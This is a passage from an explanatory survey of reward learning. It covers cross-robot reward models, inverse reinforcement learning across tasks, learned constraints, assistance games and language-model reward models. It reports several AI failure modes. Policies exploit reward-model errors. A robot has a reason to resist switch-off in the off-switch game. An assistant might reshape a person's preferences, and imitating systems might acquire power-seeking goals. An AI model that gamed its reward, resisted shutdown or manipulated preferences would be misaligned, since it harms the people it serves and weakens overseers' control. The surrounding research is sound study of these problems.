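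The model also helped unfamiliar robots learn. Its training data included no recordings of the SO-101 arm, but policies trained for that arm on the model's rewards succeeded 2.4 times as often as those from the best alternative. On a two-armed robot that was also new to the model, policies trained on recordings it selected as useful succeeded 4.5 times as often. Another robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice, but Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues don't present that robot as new to the model.

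Policies can also generalise to new bodies. *OmniAct* (2026) reports that a single policy succeeded in 63.0% of trials with simulated robots it had not been trained on. The tasks differed from Robometer's, so the results aren't directly comparable, but this result weakens the argument that transfer to a new body requires a reward.

In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well judgments carry over to a different robot, using one pair of robots in simulation and another in the real world. The table shows scores out of 100. In the memory test, a robot repeats actions and returns to similar-looking scenes, so a model has to remember what the robot has already done.

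| Model | Recognising success, usual robot | Recognising success, new robot | Memory, usual robot | Memory, new robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 78.0 |
| Flora | 90.0 | 91.5 | 90.5 | 81.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88.6 | 89.0 | 52.2 | 40.4 |
| TOPReward-8B | 67.0 | 73.6 | 39.1 | 81.1 |

The three leading models recognised success equally well on the new robot but were worse at tracking progress. TOPReward's large gain on the memory test probably doesn't reflect real understanding, because a model whose estimate simply rises over time also does well on that test. A larger version of TOPReward also tended to report progress even when the robot was undoing its work. Liu and colleagues scored only the models' judgments and didn't train policies on them.

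### When a shared feature misleads

In the debris task, a feature that tracks success for one body can mislead another. Suppose the true reward at each step is the fraction of the three pieces in the zone, and all the demonstrations come from the long stick. The stick carries the pieces with it, so its closeness to the zone rises with that fraction. If the two always match, a reward with a weight of 0.7 on closeness and 0.3 on the fraction fits the demonstrations as well as the true reward does.

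A short stick training on this reward has brought one piece into the zone. Staying there earns 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 per step, a discounted total of 8 with γ = 0.9. If fetching another piece takes ten steps away from the zone, during which closeness is zero, the trip is worth only about 3.8. The stick therefore stays, which is worth 3.33 under the true reward. Fetching both remaining pieces would have been worth about 4.90, so the transfer loss is about 1.57.

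Demonstrations from the gripper would reveal the error, because the gripper has to leave the zone between pieces. This is one benefit of learning from several bodies. It also means XIRL's tests were fairly easy, because when the short stick was left out of the demonstrations, the gripper's videos still showed pieces moving one at a time.

Current reward models make similar mistakes. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 of them on 1,117 videos of five real robots. The models often detected when a robot dropped something. But putting an object in the wrong place looks like progress, and even the specialised models that responded most clearly to this error missed it at least half the time. *RoboReward* (2026) describes an older model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, that gave 5 out of 5 to a robot whose gripper had slipped off a closed drawer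 and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened the drawer. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, found that three leading models overrated unsafe behaviour and shortcuts that human evaluators rejected.

Training a policy on such a reward can make the errors more common. In a simulated drawer task, *CriticHack* (2026) found that training on Robometer's reward increased both successes and failures involving the wrong object. Training on the true reward increased successes at least as much but left wrong-object failures unchanged. The difference in those failures was 9.2 percentage points. The robot and task were the same in both cases, so a policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes even without a change of body.

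Cameras also miss contact forces and unstable grips, so Robometer can't detect them until their effects become visible. Adding cameras can help when a view is blocked. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that all five models that could take separate camera inputs did better with a poor main view plus two others than with a good view alone. When the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, most of the models that compared pairs of images still indicated progress, and none of the 27 models had a way to indicate that it had too little information to judge.

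## What carries over when the receiving agent has a different task?

A demonstrator's behaviour reflects both its current task and preferences it would bring to any task. Someone delivering a parcel heads for a particular door, but would keep off the flower bed whichever door it was. IRL returns a single reward function that combines the goal and the preferences. An agent that reuses this reward for a new task will pursue the old goal, even if its body and surroundings are the same as the demonstrator's. To transfer only the lasting preferences, a designer has to separate them from the goal, and demonstrations of a single task rarely contain enough information for that.

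### A robot sent to another door

Suppose a delivery robot can reach door A or door B in three steps if it crosses a flower bed on the second step. Going around the bed takes five steps to door A and nine to door B. The robot gets a reward of 10 on arrival, which ends the episode, and a penalty of 6 for crossing the bed. The discount factor γ is 0.9. On the way to door A, crossing the bed has a discounted return of 8.10 − 5.40 = 2.70 and going around has a return of 6.56, so the demonstrator goes around.

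Suppose IRL recovers this reward exactly, and the robot now has a parcel for door B. With the old reward, it walks to A and earns nothing on the new task, whereas going around to B would have earned 4.30. Adding a reward of 10 for reaching B doesn't help, because reaching A still gives 10 and A is closer. The designer has to remove the reward for A, add one for B and keep the penalty for the bed.

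The rest of a learned reward can be reused for a new task only if the designer knows how much of the reward belongs to the old task. Even then, an optimal demonstrator reveals little about the rest. Any penalty above 1.71 for crossing the bed makes the robot go around it on the way to A, so the route doesn't show how far above 1.71 the penalty is. The detour to B is longer, and the robot takes it only if the penalty exceeds 4.22. A robot that learned a penalty of 2 would cross the bed on the way to B and earn 2.70 instead of 4.30.

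An entropy-regularised demonstrator reveals more about its reward. If the observer knows its whole policy, the learned reward differs from the true one only by shaping and redistribution, which are harmless while the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. The designer can then subtract the old task reward and add the new one. This subtraction can go wrong if the observer assumes the wrong randomness weight α, although the same error is harmless when the task doesn't change. Assuming twice the true α doubles every learned value, so a reward of 10 for door A is learned as 20. Subtracting the original 10 leaves 10, and the robot still goes to A.

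### Learning from corrections

Amin and colleagues assume that the designer knows the reward for each task, R, and has to learn only a second reward, θ, that stays the same across tasks. The human demonstrator acts optimally for R + θ in every task. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking even when the car boxes in its neighbours, so θ has to cover courtesy to other drivers. Both rewards depend only on the state, and every value of θ lies between −1 and 1.

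An agent that can design its own tasks learns θ from few demonstrations. It sets up an environment where the person can either stay in the starting state forever or move to a reference state worth zero. Someone who starts in the flower bed, with a task reward of 0.5 for being there, will stay only if they dislike it by less than 0.5. Each choice halves the range of possible values, and one demonstration covers every starting state. Seven demonstrations determine every value to within 0.01, however many states there are. The number needed grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error.

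Few agents can rearrange the world like this, so Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even one an adversary chooses. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If its loss exceeds ε, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the best behaviour. The agent keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true θ and plans with the θ at its centre. Each mistake shows that the true θ lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The agent discards the other half and fits the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. The total number of mistakes is then at most

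2d(d + 1) · log(4√d / ε)

where d is the number of unknown values. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. No algorithm can guarantee a number that grows more slowly than d log(1/ε). The adversary can test one unknown value at a time and set the task reward so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong.

This limit holds for any number of tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent ever learns θ. If every parcel goes to door A, the robot soon stops making mistakes but may still have the wrong penalty for the flower bed. It can then make a mistake years later, when the first parcel for door B arrives. A trampled flower and a serious accident also count equally toward the limit if both losses exceed ε.

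Amin and colleagues extend the method to people who demonstrate single trajectories instead of whole policies. The person starts from the state where the agent went wrong, because a competent person starting from the beginning might never reach that state. The upper bound on the number of mistakes then grows roughly as d²/ε².

### One task is too few

Glazer, Navon and colleagues tested the same split with neural networks in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (2024). A simulated robot arm did tasks such as closing a drawer and pressing a coffee machine's button. The researchers knew the task rewards and had to learn a "common-sense" reward for how the arm should behave in all of them. They deliberately kept this reward simple. In one version the arm had to move its gripper at a set speed, and in the other, keep the overall size of its actions at a set value.

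The method adapts AIRL by adding the known task reward to the learned function f inside the discriminator, so f has to account for only the remaining behaviour. Each task has its own policy, but all tasks share f.

When the demonstrations covered only one task and one target position, the policy trained alongside the reward learned the right speed. A new agent trained on the finished reward did not, even on the same task and target. The correlation between the learned and true common-sense rewards was only 0.18.

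The table shows the results with more varied demonstrations. It gives the new agents' speed and action size as a fraction of the intended value, so 1 is ideal. The first two rows are averages over five tasks.

| Source of the common-sense reward | Test | Speed | Action size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, five targets | Same task, new targets | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| One task, five targets | Other tasks | 0.33 | 0.56 |
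| Six tasks, five targets each | Unseen task | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| True reward | Unseen task | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| No common-sense reward | Unseen task | 0.40 | 0.52 |

When a reward learned from one task was used for another, the arm behaved about as it would have with no common-sense reward. The failure can't be due to a complicated goal, because the action-size preference doesn't depend on the state. The network had probably learned to recognise features of the one task it had seen. When the reward was learned from six tasks, features of a single task no longer explained all the demonstrations, and the learned speed reward had a correlation of 0.88 with the true one on an unseen task.

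Knowing the task reward mattered too. The new agents in the third row completed their task at least 98.9% of the time. A version that had to learn the whole reward for each task succeeded only about two thirds of the time, even though it had demonstrations of the test task.

### Which tasks, and what kind of feedback?

More tasks help only if they reveal different things. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study a teacher who knows the true reward and chooses both the environments and the type of feedback. The teacher can demonstrate a task, compare two trajectories, correct a trajectory or press an emergency stop. The reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w. Each piece of feedback shows that one trajectory is at least as good as another:

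w · (Φ⁺ − Φ⁻) ≥ 0

where Φ⁺ and Φ⁻ are the discounted feature totals of the better and worse trajectories.

Their Theorem 1 concerns two environments with the same features and true reward weights. If trajectories in the second can differ in ways that trajectories in the first can't, some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first but not all feedback from the second. For example, if no path in a garden touches a flower bed, an agent can't learn the weight on flower beds from that garden, whatever form the feedback takes.

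The best type of feedback depends on how much is available. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most, because each one shows that a trajectory beats many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow them most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones, while a demonstration shows only that the best trajectory beats the others.

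The teaching method, HSCOT, first picks environments that together can produce every constraint available from the training set, then picks the fewest pieces of feedback that cover those constraints. Larian and colleagues tested it on grids with varying layouts, some containing lava, and held out 20% of the layouts. Rewards learned this way caused no loss in the plain grids and almost none in the lava grids. Randomly chosen feedback with the same budget did worse, even though it came from slightly more environments (for demonstrations in the plain grids, an average of 5.2 compared with 4.3), so covering more environments is not enough by itself. The experiments show how informative well-chosen feedback can be, but a real learner doesn't have a teacher who can compute it from the true reward.

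One feature in the lava grids was the distance to the goal, which an agent can recompute for every layout. The delivery robot's designer could similarly reward reaching the door on the parcel's label, which works for any door, instead of reaching door A. Demonstrations of deliveries to door A alone fit both rewards, so the designer has to specify the right one or add demonstrations with other labels.

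### Sharing parts of a reward across tasks

Sometimes nobody can write down the task reward either. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build each task's reward from a shared stock of components:

θₜ = L sₜ

Here θₜ contains the reward weights for task t, each column of L is a component, and sₜ gives how much of each component the task uses. Most entries of sₜ are zero. For the delivery robot, useful components would be door A, door B and the flower bed.

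For each new task, the algorithm runs ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on the demonstrations, finds the mixture of components that best reproduces the resulting reward function, and adjusts the components to suit all the tasks so far. When the agent returns to an old task, it can recompute that task's mixture with the latest components, without running IRL again.

One experiment used 100 tasks on a grid of coloured objects, and each task assigned its own rewards to two to four colours. Another used 100 simulated drivers, each with a preferred lane and speed. After enough tasks, the algorithm learned more accurate rewards than the same IRL method did from each task separately, and agents trained on them performed better in new layouts. With recomputed mixtures, it also beat a stronger single-task method that took about 1,008 seconds per task in the object grid, compared with 17 for the algorithm.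 Later tasks often improved the rewards learned for earlier ones.

A single learned component may combine several preferences. Some components responded to one colour, but another responded to green and yellow together. If everyone who delivers to door A also avoids the flower bed, the algorithm can fit the data without separating the two preferences. The shared components help the robot make better use of demonstrations of deliveries to door B, but it still needs those demonstrations to find the right mixture.

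### New combinations of dynamics and goals

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) addresses a target environment whose dynamics and goal each appear in the demonstrations, but never together. For example, the demonstrations might show a half-cheetah running forward on its front leg and walking forward on its back leg, but never walking forward on its front leg.

The method trains two encoder networks on behaviour divided into 20 phases. Within each phase, the dynamics encoder learns to give similar outputs for states with the same dynamics, whatever the goal, and the goal encoder learns to give similar outputs for states with the same goal, whatever the dynamics. Both also learn to give different outputs for states from different phases. The reward for a state is the sum of two similarities. The first is between its dynamics encoding and the average for demonstrators with the target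 dynamics, and the second is between its goal encoding and the average for demonstrators with the target goal. Both averages use only demonstrators' states from the same phase as the state being rewarded.

On new combinations with four simulated bodies, agents earned 93–97% of an expert's return, compared with 50–57% for TraIRL, the earlier method that compresses states into one shared abstraction. When only the dynamics varied, both methods scored 96–98%, so the second encoder matters mainly when the goal changes too. Gui and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that feeds a person, gives them a drink or scratches an itch while avoiding a pillar. With their method, the arm succeeded in 62% of new combinations of task and pillar position, compared with 31% for the best of three competing methods.

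However, these agents had a lot of help. They received a random 20% of the states from a successful run in the target environment, each labelled with its phase, which is close to an outline of the solution. With 10% of the states, the half-cheetah's return fell to 53% of the expert's, and with none it fell to 4%. The designers also had to write rules for assigning the phases, and adapted them to each kind of dynamics.

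The algorithm trains the target policy alongside the reward, so the scores don't show whether a new agent could learn from the finished reward. The separation is also incomplete, since a classifier could identify the goal from the dynamics encoding 43.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

### Transferring a constraint

Some preferences that carry over to a new task are closer to rules. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* (ICRL) assumes the task reward is known and infers what the demonstrator refuses to do. It looks for actions that would have earned more reward but that the demonstrator passed up, such as a shortcut through a flower bed. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) gives the example of a car that must avoid the scene of an accident, whatever the car's destination.

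Constraints learned from a single task can be too strict, too. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out that constraint learning typically forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do. For the delivery robot, that would rule out the path to door B. Demonstrations of other tasks correct this by showing the demonstrator doing some of what the algorithm would otherwise forbid.

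A simpler alternative is to add a learned correction to the task reward, as in the flower-bed example. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. Corrections are easier to learn. Ignoring other constants, the upper limit on the number of samples they need is (1 − γ)² times the limit for the other approach, or one hundredth of it when γ = 0.9. Comparing upper limits doesn't prove that corrections need fewer samples, but they also converged faster in the experiments.

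Constraints transfer better than reward corrections when the rule is absolute. Suppose the flower bed is off limits. When a delivery to door A earns 10, a correction of −2 is enough to keep the robot out of the bed, because crossing is worth 6.30 and going around is worth 6.56. If an urgent parcel earns 20, crossing is worth 14.40 and going around is worth 13.12, so the robot crosses. A constraint that forbids the bed works however large the delivery reward is. Yue and colleagues give a similar example in which a correction of −3 keeps an agent out of a forbidden cell until the reward for the goal doubles and some of the other cells become slippery.

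A correction of −100 would have kept the robot out of the bed in both cases. The demonstrations give only a minimum size for the penalty, so corrections are unsafe when the new rewards or dynamics favour the forbidden action by more than the margin the algorithm happened to leave above that minimum.

In four grid tests, the target environments were more random than the source environments and gave between 2 and 15 times as much reward for reaching the goal. The learned corrections led agents into forbidden cells, while the learned constraints kept them out and let them collect about as much reward as the expert. A simulated half-cheetah with a forbidden area behind it showed the same pattern, although its rewards rose by only 10%.

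Learned constraints also have gaps, because ICRL penalizes an action only if breaking the rule would have earned the demonstrator more reward. For example, a robot that learns from deliveries to a door with no shortcut through the flower bed won't learn to avoid the flower bed.

Yue and colleagues state in Lemma 5.2 that a learned cost prevents every hard-constraint violation that is tempting in both the source and target environments. Their proof assumes that the learned cost is attached to the forbidden action itself, but their conditions for a cost to fit the demonstrations require only that the action lead to a cost later. Suppose a robot must never open a certain gate, which leads to a flower bed in the source environment. A cost on the flower bed fits the demonstrations, but it won't stop the robot from opening the gate if the gate leads to a road in the target environment.

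A soft constraint limits the total expected cost instead of forbidding any cost. Under new dynamics, an agent can violate such a constraint while appearing to satisfy it, even if the learned cost is assigned to the right states. In one of Yue and colleagues' examples, entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and a learned cost of 0.85, and the limit is 0.8 (all three figures omit the same discount). Both costs rule out the direct route through the cell. If an attempt to enter the cell then succeeds only 90% of the time, the expected learned cost falls to 0.765 and the agent takes that route, although the expected true cost of 0.9 is still above the limit.

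Higher task rewards alone don't cause this problem. The experimenters raised the reward for the goal from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2, with a soft constraint and no change in dynamics. The correction became unsafe at 1.6, while the learned cost stayed safe at every step.

A hard constraint is the wrong choice if the demonstrator would sometimes break the rule. Someone who normally avoids the flower bed may cross it to deliver urgent medicine, but a robot that treats the bed as forbidden would still take the long way around. Glazer and colleagues similarly note that a designer may want to discourage energy use without forbidding it. For preferences like these, the robot needs a penalty of the right size, and learning that size requires demonstrations of tasks in which breaking the rule was nearly worthwhile.

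## Should the receiving agent adopt the demonstrator's reward as its own?

A learned reward may be the wrong one for another agent to pursue, even after a designer has separated the demonstrator's lasting preferences from the current task. Someone who makes coffee every morning gives an IRL algorithm good evidence that they want coffee. A household robot that adopted this reward as its own would want coffee itself, when it should bring the person a cup. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes this as an obvious flaw in having a robot learn a person's reward function and then simply act on it. More data won't help, because the problem remains even if the robot has learned the reward perfectly.

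### Whose coffee?

Suppose the learned reward is

Rᵢ(s) = 10 if agent i has coffee in state s, and 0 otherwise

For the demonstrator, i is the person. If a designer copies the function into a robot that evaluates it for itself, i becomes the robot. With one cup in the kitchen, the robot takes the cup and keeps it. It scores 10 by its own count, while the person gets nothing. The repair is to describe the world without reference to whoever is computing the reward:

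R(s) = 10 if the person has coffee in state s, and 0 otherwise

Now the robot earns the 10 by delivering the cup. In his talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Stuart Russell calls goals like drinking coffee "indexical" because they refer to the individual who has them. Achieving a common goal, such as mitigating climate change, pleases everyone no matter who does it. Russell warns that systems trained to imitate people may pick up indexical goals, such as becoming ruler of the universe.

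The receiving agent should copy a self-referring reward when it takes the demonstrator's place. The helicopter controller had to fly its own helicopter well, and a half-cheetah trained on a reward learned from ants should run forward itself instead of pushing an ant along. Copying the reward causes problems when the two agents act side by side.

To rewrite the reward, the designer has to find every part that refers to the agent, which is hard if the reward is a neural network. The robot also has to recognise the person, observe whether they have coffee, and predict how they will respond to its actions. If the person's reward includes −1 for each step they walk, the rewritten version penalises only the person's steps. Unless the designer adds a penalty for the robot's own effort, the robot would walk a kilometre to save the person one step.

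Behaviour can settle some of these questions. A person alone in a kitchen acts the same way whether they want coffee for themselves or for everyone present, but what they do when a visitor arrives would show which they want. A person alone also has to make coffee to drink it, so an observer can't tell whether they enjoy making it until someone offers them a cup.

A demonstrator's behaviour can't show whether their reward is "I have coffee" or "this person has coffee". The two agree in every state of every environment because the demonstrator is always the same person, so observing them in a second environment doesn't help, even though it resolves much of the ambiguity about dynamics. Watching many people might show that each of them fetches coffee for themselves, but the designer would still have to decide what a robot should do.

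A language model might supply the missing assumption, since its training text includes a great deal about what people expect from helpers. *Large language models can provide normative assumptions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such models overcome the problem of learning human goals from behaviour, provided their words refer to the right things in the world. The coffee robot, for example, would need to connect the words "the person" to the actual person.

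### A game with one shared reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a game in place of a transfer. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which later papers call an assistance game, has two players, a person and a robot. Their reward at each step is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ stands for the person's preferences. The person knows θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions and observe what the other did. The reward counts equally for both.

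In a transfer, the receiving agent optimises the learned reward as if it were certain. In the game, the robot's objective is always to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and learning changes only its estimate of θ. The person knows the robot is there, so they can deliberately choose actions that inform it. Both players gain when the robot understands θ, so neither needs a separate reward to teach or learn.

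The game does not remove the ambiguity of IRL. Amin and colleagues point out that it covers a single environment, so the person's actions may not reveal what they would want in others.

### Why an expert demonstration is not the best lesson

Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator does the task as well as possible, as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot learns under that assumption. In their example, a person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ each, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

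A person with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples, so an expert demonstration is two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The second demonstration is worth 0.02 less but leads to 4.1 more reward afterwards.

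The person does best by making one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), while an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. But averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.27, because most people in this example have a clear favourite, and making two identical items shows it well enough.

Teaching could help more in a test on a grid. A simulated person steered a robot for the first half of the time, and the robot inferred a reward by maximum-entropy IRL. The robot then acted alone from a random starting cell. In one illustrated case, the expert went straight to the cell with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other cells. The teacher instead visited both high-reward areas.

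The teaching algorithm chose a path by weighing the reward collected along it against how well its features matched those the robot would expect. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, with 3 or 10 features, teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures: the true reward the robot lost, the difference in the behaviour implied by the learned and true rewards, and the distance between the two rewards. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the person to be somewhat imperfect, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many rewards that lead to the same path.

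The simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot used, which a real person usually wouldn't. The result still matters to anyone who collects demonstrations, because people who want a robot to learn will probably exaggerate, slow down or show it things they wouldn't normally bother with. An algorithm that treats this behaviour as efficient may draw the wrong conclusions.

Solving the full game is difficult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce it to a planning problem for a single agent that can't see everything, so the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by an exponential factor and drops the assumption that the person is rational. In the larger games this method could solve, the person taught through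 their actions, the robot interpreted those actions as teaching, and the person got more reward as a result.

Even so, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this kind of planning as still too slow for a robot to do while helping someone. Its method gives exact solutions when a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game. In the long run, they guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best pair of policies would earn. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

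### Adopting, serving and predicting

An agent can adopt a learned reward as its own, use it to serve the person it was learned from, or use it to predict what that person will do. Arora and Doshi list adoption and prediction as the two main applications of IRL. In one of their examples of prediction, a learner that has to get past a perimeter patrol watches the patrollers, infers their preferences and route, and uses these to avoid them. The learner keeps its own goal and uses the patrollers' reward only to predict their movements, because adopting that reward would lead it to patrol and serving the patrollers would lead it to surrender. A merging car can model the driver it has to fit in behind in much the same way.

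Different mistakes matter for each of the three uses. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) considers a chess player who loses after a blunder. A machine that assumes the player is perfectly rational might conclude that they wanted to lose. That conclusion may predict the player's next blunder quite well, but an assistant that acted on it would help the player lose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's more extreme result that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out that people are trying to get as little of what they want as possible. Because this explanation predicts the same behaviour as the ordinary one, it does no harm when the goal is prediction, but it would be disastrous for an assistant to act on it.

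Prediction is therefore the least demanding use, as long as nothing changes. But if the intruder blocks a corridor, the prediction depends on parts of the reward that the patrollers' usual route may not reveal. In *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) study how to predict agents' behavior in a modified environment. They pool data from many agents with different rewards in one environment and assume that these rewards combine a few shared components. One agent's data can then fill in states that another never visited. In their experiments, the learned rewards transferred to new environments with less loss than those from competing methods.

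Adopting the demonstrator's reward can be reasonable, even when the two agents live side by side. Russell suggests that people form some of their own preferences by a process like IRL, adopting the preferences that explain the behaviour of those around them.

### Two agents and one cup

An agent that adopts a self-referring reward can become the demonstrator's rival. Suppose a person and a robot can both reach for a single cup, and each gets a reward of 10 for having it. If only one reaches, that one gets the cup. If both reach, it spills and each loses 2. If neither reaches, both get nothing.

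The person recorded the demonstrations alone, so they show that reaching is always best. If both agents always reach, the coffee spills every morning. If they adjust to each other instead, they may end up each reaching with probability 5/6, where neither can gain by changing. The cup then spills about 69% of the time, and both average zero reward. The two agents have the same reward formula but opposed interests. With the rewritten reward, the robot can't do better than to wait, and the person gets the coffee.

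Rewriting the reward doesn't resolve conflicts between people. If two neighbours want the same parking space, two robots that faithfully serve them will compete for it. Russell lists such conflicts as an open problem for his approach, along with people who care about having more than others and people whose preferences are evil.

The example with the cup shows that an agent's best policy depends on what the other agent does. Since other agents are part of the dynamics, a new partner or opponent changes the dynamics. A footballer's learned reward might include credit for passing to the left because the teammate there usually scored. The reward would still credit that pass after a weaker player replaced the teammate, just as folded shaping gave a merging car credit for attempts that no longer succeeded. If the new partner is also learning, the dynamics keep changing.

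Research on multi-agent IRL mostly measures how closely recovered rewards match the true ones, or how closely agents trained on them resemble the experts. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) extended AIRL to games with several players and recovered rewards that correlated highly with the true ones. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (Jeon, Barde and colleagues, 2020) made the approach work with more agents and less experience. Agents trained on its recovered rewards resembled the experts more closely than agents trained on rewards from earlier methods. This does test the rewards by retraining, but resembling the original team doesn't show that an agent would do well with a different one.

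Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) study a case closer to this question in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*. In their simulated search-and-rescue task, two players with different roles find and evacuate victims. The method first estimates which of several standard reward profiles each player seems to follow, then infers one player's reward while using those profiles to simulate the other. It recovered players' rewards whether or not they knew their teammates, but success depended heavily on the choice of initial profiles, because an observer who misjudges the teammate will also misjudge the player.

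### Russell's proposal and an objection to it

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes that all AI be built to serve humans. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates his three principles: a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. In his 2022 essay, Russell writes that our objectives are "in us, and not in the machines".

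On this view, "the person has coffee" is still a dangerous reward if the robot treats it as certain, because the robot can't fetch coffee when it is off and so has a reason to resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) argues that uncertainty about the reward removes this reason. Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets the person decide, and they switch it off only when the plan is bad, the average is 5.

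The argument depends on the person deciding well. If they make the wrong choice with probability ε, deferring is worth 5 − 8ε, so the robot does better by going ahead once ε exceeds 0.375. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning about our preferences, or might value it but still not be certain to learn our actual preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using the demonstrator's reward as the target, because people's preferences change, depend on context and on other people, and are sometimes incomplete, since a person may have no settled way to weigh one value against another. So an assistant that works for someone over many years has no fixed θ to learn. It might also find it easier to change the person's preferences than to satisfy them, for example by getting someone who loves carefully brewed coffee used to instant. Russell acknowledges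 both problems and asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of the two. The blog review *Russell's Human Compatible* raises the more practical objection that modelling everyone's preferences about everything would be a huge and expensive change to how engineers build AI.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an AI system with standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than with preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how they trade off cost and quality. Fetching coffee is surely one of these tasks. For broader assistants, their objection to using preferences is strong, but it concerns what good service consists of. It gives a robot no reason to adopt its owner's reward, since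 a good assistant would also bring the coffee to its owner rather than drink it.

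## Do reward models carry over from one language model to another?

A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train one on people's judgments, then use its scores to train a language model. Many instead download a reward model that someone else built from a different language model. The task stays the same, but the language model being trained is different and typically writes different answers. In published tests, it usually improves, but sometimes by far less than it would with a reward model from its own family. The reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much the language model will improve.

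### How developers train and use a reward model

Most reward models learn from comparisons, not demonstrations, so this is not IRL in the strict sense. People, or another AI model standing in for them, see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. The developer takes an existing language model, called the base model, and replaces the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. Training adjusts the network until this formula fits the recorded choices:

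P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / ( exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) )

If one answer scores 2 points more than the other, the formula predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time.

The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead changes the language model itself, to maximise

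E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the model before training, KL measures how far the trained model π has moved from it, and λ sets how much that counts.

The earlier problems with dynamics mostly disappear for language models, because the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and the episode then ends. Comparisons leave one number per prompt undetermined, since adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no comparison. It doesn't change which answer is best either, so an exact reward would be correct for every language model. But real reward models are reliable only on answers like those in their training data, the same weakness that made new agents fail in control tasks. Even training with a correct reward can be slow.

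### When every answer gets about the same score

Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if it scores above the model's average, and less likely if it scores below. For a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for each answer, and leaving out the KL penalty, the push on answer y is

π(y | x) · ( r(x, y) − r̄ )

where r̄ is the average score of the model's answers to that prompt. If all the answers the model is likely to write score about the same, every push is weak and the model barely changes.

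Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this spread by the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from r̄. They prove that the time RLHF needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 / (variance)^(1/3)

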